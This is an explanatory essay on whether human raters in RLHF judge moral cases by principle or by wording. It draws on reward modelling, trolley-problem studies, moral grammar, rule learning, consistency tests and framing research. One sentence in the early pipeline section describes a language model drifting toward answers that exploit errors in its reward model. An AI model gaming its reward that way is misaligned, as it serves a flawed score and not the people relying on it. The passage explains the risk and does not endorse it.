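# Do human raters judge by moral principle or by surface cues?

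## Two ways a rater's judgments could extend to new cases

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A person called a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices, called comparison data, and uses them to shape how the model answers everyone else.

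Few of a model's conversations will match one that a rater saw. When a conversation raises a question of right or wrong, the developer usually hopes that the model has learned the moral principle behind the raters' choices, not the wording or style that happened to go with them. This assumes that the raters themselves judged by principle. If people's moral judgments depend on how a case is worded, then the judgments of a model that imitates them faithfully will too.

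### How choices become scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual training sequence. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next piece of text from a huge body of writing, and they train it further on good answers that people wrote. Then they have people compare answers, partly because choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer.

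From many such records the developers train a reward model, whose job is to score answers as raters would. It is often a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. What connects the numbers to the choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which has become the default for this purpose, according to *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026):

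P(A is preferred to B, given x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are their scores. P is the probability that a rater prefers A. The logistic function, σ, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. If A scores one point higher, P is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, P is about 88%. Because P depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a score is not an absolute measure of how good an answer is.

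Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If a rater chose A where the model had given A only a 30% chance, training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to the remaining 70%. If the model had given A a 99% chance, the scores would barely change. The procedure doesn't use the rater's reason for choosing A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the raters were using on the cases they saw. In the PRISM example, that might have been accuracy, length, or the modest tone.

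In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to where it started. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is used because the reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty the language model could drift toward answers that exploit errors in the scores. The penalty limits this drift but doesn't correct the scores.

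The pipeline also assumes that each rater has a preference about the answer, that the task captures that preference, and that pooling the choices of raters who disagree recovers the true signal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list these assumptions in *Position*, which argues that RLHF data may not record genuine preferences. They doubt that the first two always hold, and when they analyzed two datasets, they found that raters were inconsistent in systematic ways.

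### Same past judgments, different rules

Raters generalize when they apply their earlier judgments to new cases. They generalize by principle if the new judgment depends on the features that make an act right or wrong, even if they couldn't name those features, and by surface cue if it depends on wording, order, length or style.

The two ways can be hard to tell apart. Suppose Dana promised to help a friend move house but stayed at home instead. A writer could describe the same facts by saying that Dana ditched her friend and lazed on the sofa all day, or that she missed the move and enjoyed a restful day at home. Now suppose someone has read many pairs of stories like this and said each time which person behaved better. By accident, every broken promise was described in harsh words and every kept promise in kind ones. If the reader always sided with the person who kept the promise, we can't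 tell from those choices whether the reader cared about the promises or recoiled from the harsh words.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the record fits equally well if a story loses three points for a broken promise and none for harsh words, none for the promise and three for the words, or one and a half for each. All three versions give a three-point gap in every past pair, so each predicts that the reader will side with the promise-breaker about 5% of the time. No number of additional pairs of the same kind would favor one version over another.

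A new pair does. Put a broken promise in kind words beside a kept promise in harsh words. If only the promise counts, the chance that the reader sides with the promise-breaker is still 5%. If only the words count, it jumps to 95%. If both count equally, it is a coin toss. (Real comparison data may contain cues that accompany merit nearly as closely as the harsh words do here, which makes trouble for reward models in particular.)

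### The invariance test and the sensitivity test

To find out which rule a judge follows, researchers therefore need cases where the two rules lead to different judgments, and they build them in two ways. An invariance test changes how a case is presented but keeps its moral content, and checks whether the judgment stays the same. A sensitivity test changes the moral content but keeps the presentation nearly the same, and checks whether the judgment changes. Both kinds of test have a history in software testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced a checklist for testing language software, includes an "invariance test", in which the output should stay the same, and a "directional expectation test", in which it should change in a stated direction. These tests are appealing partly because the tester doesn't need an answer key, only a view about which changes should matter.

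That view can be harder to apply than it sounds. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) cautiously changes exactly one morally irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as sunny weather to rainy or morning to evening, and leaves relationships, intentions and outcomes alone. Varying the wording between kind and harsh is riskier, because it may also change the content. "Enjoyed a restful day" might suggest to some readers that Dana badly needed the rest, which would be an excuse, and a reader who judged her more gently for that reason would be responding to content.

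Applied to Dana, the two tests sort judges into four groups.

| | Passes the sensitivity test: the judgment changes when Dana keeps the promise | Fails the sensitivity test: the judgment does not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the invariance test:** new wording leaves the judgment alone | Faults Dana for breaking the promise, in either wording, and not for keeping it | Gives every story the same rating |
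| **Fails the invariance test:** new wording moves the judgment | Faults broken promises more than kept ones, but also harsh stories more than kind ones | Faults Dana whenever the words are harsh, whatever she did |

The top right cell shows why invariance alone proves little. A judge who rates everything alike will never change a rating because of the wording, but has no moral discernment. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a language model giving generic, template-like answers would score as perfectly invariant on their own test. The bottom left cell is the opposite case, and probably the more realistic one for people. Someone can see that breaking a promise is worse than keeping it and still be swayed by tone.

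Measurements on AI systems show that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine language models on three dilemmas, each in five paraphrases and at five levels of moral stakes. In one dilemma, a support agent must decide whether to recommend a costlier plan to a confused elderly customer who had turned one down for lack of money. The stakes rose with the price, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, while the rates for Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed. Yet in one of the three dilemmas, with the stakes held fixed, paraphrasing alone moved the same Claude model's rate by 99 percentage points.

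The two may even be in tension. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studied image classifiers, which can err by changing their output when the pictured object stays the same, or by keeping their output when the object changes. It found that guarding against one error could make the other worse. This may not hold for people's moral judgments, but the possibility is a reason to use both tests and not to infer one result from the other.

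### The trolley cases and three principles of harm

Much of the evidence on human moral judgment comes from a small set of imaginary emergencies. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) describes the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) gave the problem the two versions that psychologists now use most. In the switch case, a bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley away from five people and onto one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a very heavy man off a bridge into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren and Bazerman, 2017) reports that most people would throw the switch but would not push the man.

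Whether that pattern is principled depends on the principle. If only the number of lives matters, the two cases are morally the same, so the pair is an invariance test and most people fail it. If it matters how the death comes about, the pair is a sensitivity test and most people pass. A surface cue therefore has to mean a feature that is irrelevant *under the principle being tested*, and we can't choose that principle by experiment.

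Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three candidates:

- **The action principle:** harm by action is worse than equivalent harm by omission.
- **The intention principle:** harm that someone intends as the means to a goal is worse than equivalent harm that the person foresees as a side effect.
- **The contact principle:** harm by physical contact with the victim is worse than equivalent harm without it.

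The intention principle is a version of what philosophers call the doctrine of double effect. Foot illustrates it by supposing that the man on the side track finds a foothold and clings on as the tram goes by. The driver would not then get down and kill him with a crowbar, because the man's death was never part of the plan. In the footbridge case, the man's body stops the trolley, so the plan would fail without him in the way.

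The switch and footbridge cases differ in both intention and physical contact, so comparing them cannot show which difference people respond to. Cushman and colleagues separated the two with matched cases that change one factor at a time. In the central case, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge, and the man's body slows a runaway boxcar and saves five people. Frank pushes the man instead, which adds contact. Jeff does not pull a lever that would keep the man from falling, so the harm comes from an omission instead of an action. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track and, as a side effect, drops the man in front of it, so he foresees the death but does not intend it. Comparing Evan's case with each of the others isolates one principle.

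In that study, "principle" means a single factor that consistently shifts people's judgments, which is less than it means in ordinary speech. It implies nothing about the mental process behind the shift or about whether the factor ought to count. Thomson, for one, thought that wobbling a handrail so that the man topples off the bridge would be just as impermissible as shoving him. On her view, physical contact in itself looks much more like a surface cue than a moral principle.

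### Who sees which version

In a between-group design, each person reads one randomly assigned version of a case. People don't know that another version exists, so they can't adjust their answer to be consistent across versions. However, the experiment yields only group averages. If 70% approve of an act under one wording and 50% under another, at least 20% of people would have answered differently had they seen the other wording. The figure could be as high as 80% if many shifts in opposite directions cancelled out.

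In a within-person design, the same person judges both versions of a scenario, so the experimenter can count individual switches. Cushman and colleagues used this design, and the 332 people in their analysis each rated 32 scenarios from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). But a person who recognizes the second version may repeat the earlier answer to look consistent, which hides an effect, or may think harder because of the comparison, which changes the judgment being studied. The order of the scenarios can also affect answers, so the researchers varied it from person to person. Some people would also answer the same question differently on another day, and a raw count of switches includes that retest noise.

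Psychologists who have run such experiments describe human judgment in rather different ways. In *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) use the theory of grammar as a model for the view that people follow moral principles they often cannot state. Ghafouri and colleagues apply to raters the view that people often have no settled judgment to report and build one from cues in the question when asked. Barak-Corren and Bazerman test the view that people's separate judgments may conflict but become more consistent when people compare cases side by side and look for a principle they can endorse.

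## The view that people follow moral principles they often cannot state

Most English speakers would say "a big red barn" and never "a red big barn", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. They can also apply it to a noun they have just learned. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky explain such abilities by a grammar, a set of rules that speakers use unconsciously and that covers new sentences.

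Moral grammar is the idea that people judge right and wrong much as they judge whether a sentence is grammatical, by following rules they often can't state. The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser are among its best-known defenders. On their account, someone who hears how a person died first works out, quickly and without awareness, who did what, what caused the death, and whether the death was a means to a goal or a side effect. The listener then applies rules about causes and intentions to reach a verdict. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, distinguish the "operative" principles that produce people's judgments from the "expressed" principles they offer when asked for a reason. The two may differ, so a person who can't explain a judgment may still have followed a rule in making it.

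If this view is right, human choices reflect a rule that extends to new cases, which would help developers who train models on those choices. If raters can't state the rule, collecting their choices may be the best way to learn it.

### Judgments and the reasons people give

To see whether people share such rules, Hauser and colleagues put trolley cases on a public website, where about 5,000 people from 120 countries, most of them English-speaking, judged them. In their version of the switch case, a passenger named Denise can turn a runaway train, and in their version of the footbridge case, Frank can shove the man. Among people who saw Denise's case first, 89% thought she was allowed to turn the train, while among those who saw Frank's case first, 11% thought he was allowed to shove the man.

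Those two cases differ in several ways, so the researchers also wrote a closer pair. Ned and Oscar each throw a switch that sends a train onto a side loop, away from five people. Ned's train stops because it hits a heavy man on the loop. Oscar's train stops because it hits a heavy object, and a man standing in front of the object dies. Only Ned's plan depends on the train hitting the man. On first viewing, 56% of people accepted what Ned did and 72% accepted what Oscar did.

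Both gaps turned up in every group that was large enough to test, whether the researchers divided people by age, religion, education or sex. People who had studied moral philosophy gave much the same answers as people who had not. A shared grammar would produce this uniformity. It is harder to explain if people reason consciously from whatever principles their schooling or religion gave them. (The sample was still a narrow one, made up of English readers who had chosen to take a morality test online.)

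A gap of 16 percentage points between groups does not show how many individuals draw the distinction. When the same people saw Ned's and Oscar's cases in one session, only 5.8% judged them differently, presumably because the stories looked so alike that people repeated their first answer. The researchers later wrote to people who had seen only one of the two cases and had, as predicted, either accepted Oscar's action or rejected Ned's. About 20 weeks after their first judgment, 207 of them judged the other case, and 33% ended up accepting Oscar's action and rejecting Ned's. Some of them may have changed their minds in the meantime, so part of the 33% is probably retest noise.

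People who accepted Denise's action and rejected Frank's had to explain why they judged the two differently. The standard was lenient, and an explanation passed if it gave any real difference between the stories as the reason. The researchers set aside blank answers and answers that added facts to the story. Even so, 70% of the remaining 330 explanations failed. Some people said they had a gut feeling. Others justified Denise's action by the number of lives saved and rejected Frank's because killing is wrong, without explaining why they used different reasons. For Ned and Oscar, only 3 of 23 usable explanations passed.

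The cases about Evan, Frank, Jeff and Dennis come from a set of 18 matched pairs that Cushman and colleagues wrote, six for each principle of harm. After rating the scenarios, people explained up to five of the contrasts they had drawn between paired scenarios, with both texts in front of them.

| Principle | Pairs with a clear difference in the predicted direction | Average gap in ratings, on a 7-point scale | Explanations that could account for the judgments | Explanations that denied any moral difference |
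|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action (doing harm is worse than allowing it) | 6 of 6 | 0.26 to 1.69 | 81% | 2% |
| Intention (harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect) | 6 of 6 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 32% | 17% |
| Contact (harm by touch is worse than harm without it) | 5 of 6 | 0.10 to 1.07 | 60% | 13% |

The percentages are shares of the 526 explanations, not of people. They fit the moral-grammar view best for the intention principle, which shifted ratings in all six pairs although people could seldom say why. In 22% of the explanations for those pairs, people said they didn't know how to justify their answers. The 81% for the action principle is weaker evidence of conscious reasoning from that principle than it seems, because a person who saw two nearly identical stories side by side could spot the difference afterwards and offer it as the reason. Cushman and colleagues acknowledge this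 and say their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at showing that it took place.

Participants' ratings of Evan, who drops a man in order to stop the boxcar, and Dennis, who drops him as a side effect, differed by 0.50 points on average. This difference varied widely from person to person, with a standard deviation of 1.68, so many people probably rated the two cases alike or in the opposite order to the average. The data are better evidence of a tendency across the whole sample than of a rule that every person applies every time.

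The rules may not be moral at all. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the contrasts between action and omission, and between means and side effect, also change how people see events in nonmoral terms, and that these perceptions account for at least part of the effect on moral judgment. For example, someone who pulls a lever may seem to cause a death more than someone who leaves the lever alone. If so, a single simple rule, such as "don't cause harm on purpose", could produce the pattern in the table, with the finer distinctions coming from ordinary thinking about causes and purposes. People would still be responding to what happened in the story rather than to its style. But the principle a researcher infers from their judgments wouldn't be the one they follow, and the two could lead to different judgments when causes are hard to see.

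### Learning a rule from a few examples

Few parents tell their children that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming someone as a side effect. Mikhail argues that children get too little evidence to learn distinctions like this one, so part of the moral grammar must be innate. The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks children have enough evidence and learn the scope of a rule by unconscious statistical inference. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) sets out and assesses his account.

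The inference depends on the size principle: when several hypotheses fit the evidence and one lies inside another, the smallest is the most probable. May illustrates it with dice. A friend owns dice with six to ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a ten-sided die rolls below six only half the time, so the chance of twelve such rolls is (5/10)^12, or about 0.02%. For the six-sided die it is (5/6)^12, or about 11%, which makes the six-sided die about 460 times as likely as the ten-sided one.

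Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, apply this to rules. A narrow rule might forbid only causing some outcome, while a wide rule also forbids letting it happen. Suppose there are ten ways to cause the outcome and ten ways to let it happen, and that a learner hears about violations picked at random. With n examples, all of them acts, the evidence favors the narrow rule by

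P(examples | narrow) / P(examples | wide) = (size of wide rule / size of narrow rule)^n

Here the wide rule covers twice as many cases as the narrow one, so four examples favor the narrow rule by 2^4, or 16 to 1. People could learn the intention principle in the same way, because the harms they cause on purpose are a subset of the harms they foresee. A child who hears only about classmates hurt on purpose has reason to infer the narrower rule against hurting people on purpose.

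The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which people saw sample violations of an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. When every sample involved someone whose action caused an outcome, people extended the rule to other actions and other outcomes, but not to someone who failed to prevent an outcome. They extended it to such failures only when the samples included some.

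This is generalization in the strict sense, because the learner sees a few labeled cases and must judge others that differ in their details. People carried over an abstract feature, the link between an action and its result, and ignored the details. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that a single sample violation was enough for people to infer a rule that prohibits only acts. With the sizes I assumed above, one example would favor the narrow rule by just 2 to 1.

 

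Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn from experience to expect a new rule to forbid an act, because most of the rules they already know do. An innate expectation would equally well explain how quickly people learn such rules.

No set of rules covers every case, so people also need a way to judge the cases their rules don't cover. One option is a default, which philosophers call a closure principle, such as treating whatever no rule forbids as permitted. In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues study how adults and children use such principles when the rules they have learned don't settle a case. Mikhail thinks the default is part of an innate grammar, while Nichols argues that people could learn it from the way others teach them.

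For raters, the quality of the rules matters more than their origin, and the size principle does little to guarantee quality. It assumes that the examples are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. If adults mention acts more than omissions only because acts are easier to notice, a long run of acts is weak evidence of the rule's true scope. The same inference also yields parochial rules. A child who hears only about thefts from neighbors may reasonably conclude that stealing from strangers is fine.

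*Learning social rules* argues that learning whatever scope the examples suggest makes sense for arbitrary rules, and even for laws, but that moral rules shouldn't be arbitrary. It proposes asking what a rule is for. A law that lets men vote but not women fails this test, because it is hard to think of a purpose of voting that applies only to men. *Resource-rational contractualism* offers a related account: moral rules are low-effort substitutes for the agreements people would reach if they had time to negotiate. May adds that some moral change doesn't look like statistical learning. Many Americans came to accept gay people after someone they already loved came out and they could not reconcile that love with their general disapproval. People who extend a rule by its purpose, or revise it to remove an inconsistency, are also generalizing by principle, but they may reach very different verdicts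 from people who infer the narrowest rule that fits the examples.

### Consistent trade-offs

Many moral questions require balancing values, and people may answer them using something more like a set of weights than a rule. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested whether people balance values consistently. They described a war that country A is certain to win. Country A can bomb country B's civilians, and the more civilians it kills, the sooner B surrenders and the fewer soldiers die. People chose the combination of civilian and soldier deaths that felt morally right to them, with options ranging from sacrificing no civilians to sacrificing all of them.

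The researchers judged consistency by the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which economists use to check whether a series of choices could come from one stable ranking of the options. Suppose Rosa faces two versions of the war. Each pair of numbers gives the civilians spared and soldiers saved, in millions.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives at stake | 4 million civilians, 6 million soldiers | 2 million civilians, 7 million soldiers |
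| Soldiers saved per civilian sacrificed | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Some of the options | (4, 0), (2, 3), (0, 6) | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) |
| Rosa's choice | (0, 6) | (2, 0) |

Rosa sacrificed every civilian in version 1, where each death saved 1.5 more soldiers, but refused to sacrifice any in version 2, where each death saved 3.5. No single ranking of the outcomes allows both choices. In version 1, she chose (0, 6), which spares no civilians and saves six soldiers, over (2, 3). Since (2, 3) is better than (2, 0), which spares as many civilians but saves fewer soldiers, she ranks (0, 6) above (2, 0). In version 2, she chose (2, 0) over (0, 7), which is better than (0, 6), so she also ranks (2, 0) above (0, 6).

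GARP rules out every contradiction of this kind, including those that appear only through a chain of choices. If someone's choices imply, directly or through intermediate options, that x is at least as right as y, then no choice may imply that y is more right than x. The axiom doesn't require any particular ranking, so Rosa could have satisfied it by sacrificing everyone both times, or no one either time.

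The 1,745 American adults in the study each judged 21 versions of the war, then judged them again with one fact changed. In the baseline story, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In one changed story the civilians had supported the war, and in the other the soldiers had volunteered. A person could violate the axiom up to 152 times in each set of 21 judgments, and someone choosing at random would typically do so 61 times. Guzmán and colleagues found that 71% of people never violated it in the baseline story, and 77% and 78% never did in the two changed stories.

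Some of those people satisfied the axiom automatically because they always sacrificed all the civilians or always spared them all. The test is harder for people who sometimes chose a compromise, and 59% of them had no violations in the baseline story. The researchers also simulated people who responded to the numbers as the real sample did on average, but whose 21 answers came from different people. These simulated people typically had 45 violations, and almost none had zero.

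People also responded to the facts about consent, in a direction that is easy to defend. The researchers estimated the weight that an average judge put on civilians' lives, where 0.5 would mean equal concern for civilians and soldiers. The weight was 0.61 in the baseline story, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered.

Researchers disagree about what produces this consistency. In the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, an emotional alarm against doing harm competes with a calculation of benefits. Greene replied to the study that his theory allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that even if it does, it can't explain why the compromises are consistent with one another. They favor a mechanism that ranks all the options and picks the best one available. They think deliberate reasoning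 couldn't do this because a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons.

However, someone who used the simpler method of always sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers would also never violate the axiom, at least before the options were rounded to whole millions, because those choices happen to maximize the product of the two numbers. So consistent compromises don't by themselves show that a person weighed anything. But the sample as a whole did something subtler, saving a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian's death saved more of them.

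Consistency also doesn't make a trade-off principled. A judge who gave one ethnic group's lives a tenth of the weight of another's could satisfy GARP. The test also checks consistency only within one version of the story. Guzmán and colleagues believe that the mind builds a ranking for each occasion and then discards it, which is how the weights could change when the story made the soldiers volunteers. That change was morally relevant. But if an irrelevant word had changed the weights, people could have been just as consistent within each version, and the test would have missed the framing effect.

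### One word changed

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short scenarios about more everyday conduct from earlier studies and reworded each one slightly so that its meaning changed a great deal. For example, they changed "shame" to "shave" in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him". They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They also gave the scenarios to four language models, along with some example ratings, and averaged ten runs of each model.

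People's average rating of the beard-cutter rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), but the model rated both at about 3.8. It also rated closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito almost as negatively as closing it on an elderly neighbor.

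| | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Average size of the shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 |

A correlation near 1 means that the reworded scenarios received almost the same pattern of ratings as the originals. On the original scenarios, every model agreed with people almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, but on the reworded ones the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Anyone who tested the models only on the familiar originals would have concluded that they judged as people do.

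Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize by similarity of text rather than meaning. The results for Llama and Centaur are less clear-cut. Their ratings moved about half as far as people's did, and their correlations did not differ reliably from the human figure after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, did no better than Llama, so in this study the extra training did not make the model respond to meaning as people do.

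All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their results are weak evidence about current systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, responded far more strongly to the moral stakes in Libert and colleagues' dilemma about the elderly customer than GPT-4o-mini did to the changes of meaning here. The human results don't become outdated as new models replace old ones.

Those results are strong evidence that people's moral judgments depend on what happened in a story, not just on its wording. There is no correct value for the human correlation, though, because the rewordings changed the moral content by different amounts. A few of the ratings also look odd. Leaving children in a hot car for two seconds was still rated −1.87, against −3.35 for two hours. Helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, instead of across it, was rated a favorable 1.76. Perhaps some people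 skimmed and missed the change, read the new sentence charitably, or let the tone of a familiar kind of story influence their answer. Raters who work quickly could do the same.

The test also can't show which principle people were using, because almost any moral outlook distinguishes shaving a man from shaming him. Nor can it show whether rewording a case without changing its meaning would sway the same people.

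### Principles that people would disown

Even if people follow unstated principles, they may not want to keep them. The contact principle is the clearest case. People could usually identify it when Cushman and colleagues asked them to explain their answers, but some then rejected it. One person admitted being fooled because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man, and added, "that view is hard to justify now."

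Greene makes a broader argument about a closely related factor, personal force, which is roughly the use of one's own muscles to harm someone directly. As Dale and Gawronski summarize the argument in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, personal force strongly influences people's refusals to sacrifice one person for several, but it is morally irrelevant, so those refusals are at least somewhat unreliable. Many cognitive scientists reject Greene's dual-process theory on empirical grounds, but the worry about personal force depends only on the finding that force affects judgments and the moral premise that it shouldn't.

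A defender of moral grammar can reply that a rule isn't bad just because people can't justify it. Speakers can't justify the order of their adjectives either. But the comparison with grammar is weaker on this point, because a grammatical rule is correct if speakers of the language follow it, whereas a whole community can follow a moral rule that is wrong. Some philosophers do defend the intention principle on reflection. Ordinary people seem less attached to it. Barak-Corren and Bazerman found that people tend to abandon it when they consider both kinds of case together.

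## The view that moral judgments are built from cues in the question

People who drop a principle as soon as they see two cases together may never have held it. Perhaps they had no settled opinion about harming someone as a means, and formed each answer as they read the case. On this view, people often have no stored judgment about a moral question, so they make one on the spot that depends partly on the wording of the question, the cases that came before it and the kind of answer requested.

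Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes three views of values. People might report their values as best they can, perhaps with some bias, as they do their body temperature. They might simply know their values, as they know the multiplication table. Or their values might not exist until someone asks. Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third view best, at least for choices that are important, complex and unfamiliar.

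### Why construction differs from random error

Slovic's main evidence comes from gambles, where it is easy to say what consistency requires. On the floor of a Las Vegas casino, he and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets such as this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- **Safe bet:** an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- **Long shot:** a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

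A safe bet and a long shot are each worth nine chips on average. People first chose one of them, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet set a higher price on the long shot.

Some inconsistency is normal, because even people with fixed preferences misread questions and press the wrong button. But such mistakes should go in both directions, and these reversals went mostly in one. Judging from the figures, only about one in ten of the people who chose the long shot set a higher price on the safe bet. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. If that is right, reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money, and the rate did fall from 41% to 24% when people could win things like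 a movie pass or a dinner for two.

The same thing can happen when lives are at stake. In a problem about road safety, 67% of people chose the program that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the two programs with one number missing and filled in the value that would make them equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the program that saved more lives. People seem to favor the feature that is easiest to defend as the most important when they choose, whereas filling in a number makes them trade one feature against another.

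The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed an experiment to discredit the evidence for preference reversals, but confirmed it instead. Later researchers eliminated reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few moral questions come with any of these.

The difference between construction and random error matters to anyone who pools judgments. Suppose that a share *p* of people truly favor an option, and that everyone gives the wrong answer by accident with the same probability *e*. The share who appear to favor the option is

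observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If 80% of people truly favor one of two options and 10% of answers are mistakes, 74% will appear to favor it. Mistakes pull the result toward 50% but can't push it past 50% unless most answers are mistaken, so with enough people, the result will still show the true majority. But if the question itself creates part of the preference, a larger sample only gives a more precise answer to that question, and different wording may produce the opposite majority.

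### The disease problem

In the best-known experiment on framing, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read the same outcomes described as deaths. The majority's choice reversed between the two groups.

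| | Sure program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| **Lives saved** (152 people) | 200 people will be saved. **72% chose this.** | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that no one will be. **28% chose this.** |
| **Deaths** (155 people) | 400 people will die. **22% chose this.** | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will. **78% chose this.** |

The sure program and the gamble are each the same in both versions, since if 200 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die. Yet support for the sure program fell by 50 percentage points, and the majority chose the gamble instead. Some critics deny that the two descriptions give readers the same information.

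Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by the starting point from which people count gains and losses. "Saved" suggests a starting point at which all 600 people die, so every survivor is a gain. "Die" suggests one at which everyone lives, so every death is a loss. They also propose that each further gain or loss adds less to the total than the one before. For illustration, suppose that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root:

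- **Lives saved:** the sure program is worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and the gamble is worth 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2.
- **Deaths:** the sure program is worth −√400 = −20, and the gamble is worth 2/3 × −√600 ≈ −16.3.

The sure program scores higher in the first version and the gamble in the second. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.) Someone who judged this way would be following one consistent rule in both versions. But the rule depends on the starting point, which the writer of the question chose.

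### How much wording matters on average

A 50-point gap isn't typical. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment compared a positive and a negative description of the same moral options. In the between-group experiments, the average effect was d = 0.50, so the wording moved judgments by half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread.

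To turn this into a percentage, imagine that people's leanings toward an option form a bell curve, or normal distribution, and that everyone whose leaning is above some cutoff chooses the option. A more favorable wording moves the whole curve up by *d* standard deviations. If a share *p* chose the option before, the new share is

new share = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + d )

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its middle, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. When a choice splits evenly, an effect of 0.50 raises support from 50% to about 69%. When 90% of people already favor the option, it raises support only to about 96%. Wording can therefore change the most answers where people are divided. By the same conversion, Tversky and Kahneman's original result amounts to an effect of about 1.36, nearly three times the average.

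Even the average is probably too high. Few of the small published studies found weak effects, and suspiciously many results lay right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues suspect that journals rejected weaker results, or that some researchers adjusted their analyses until their results crossed the threshold. To correct for this, they used trim-and-fill, a method that adds hypothetical missing studies until the results are spread evenly around the average. It added 93 studies and lowered the estimate to 0.22, an effect that would raise support from 50% to about 59%. This estimate is also rough, because the added studies are guesses, but it is more sensible to expect a shift of nine points than one of fifty.

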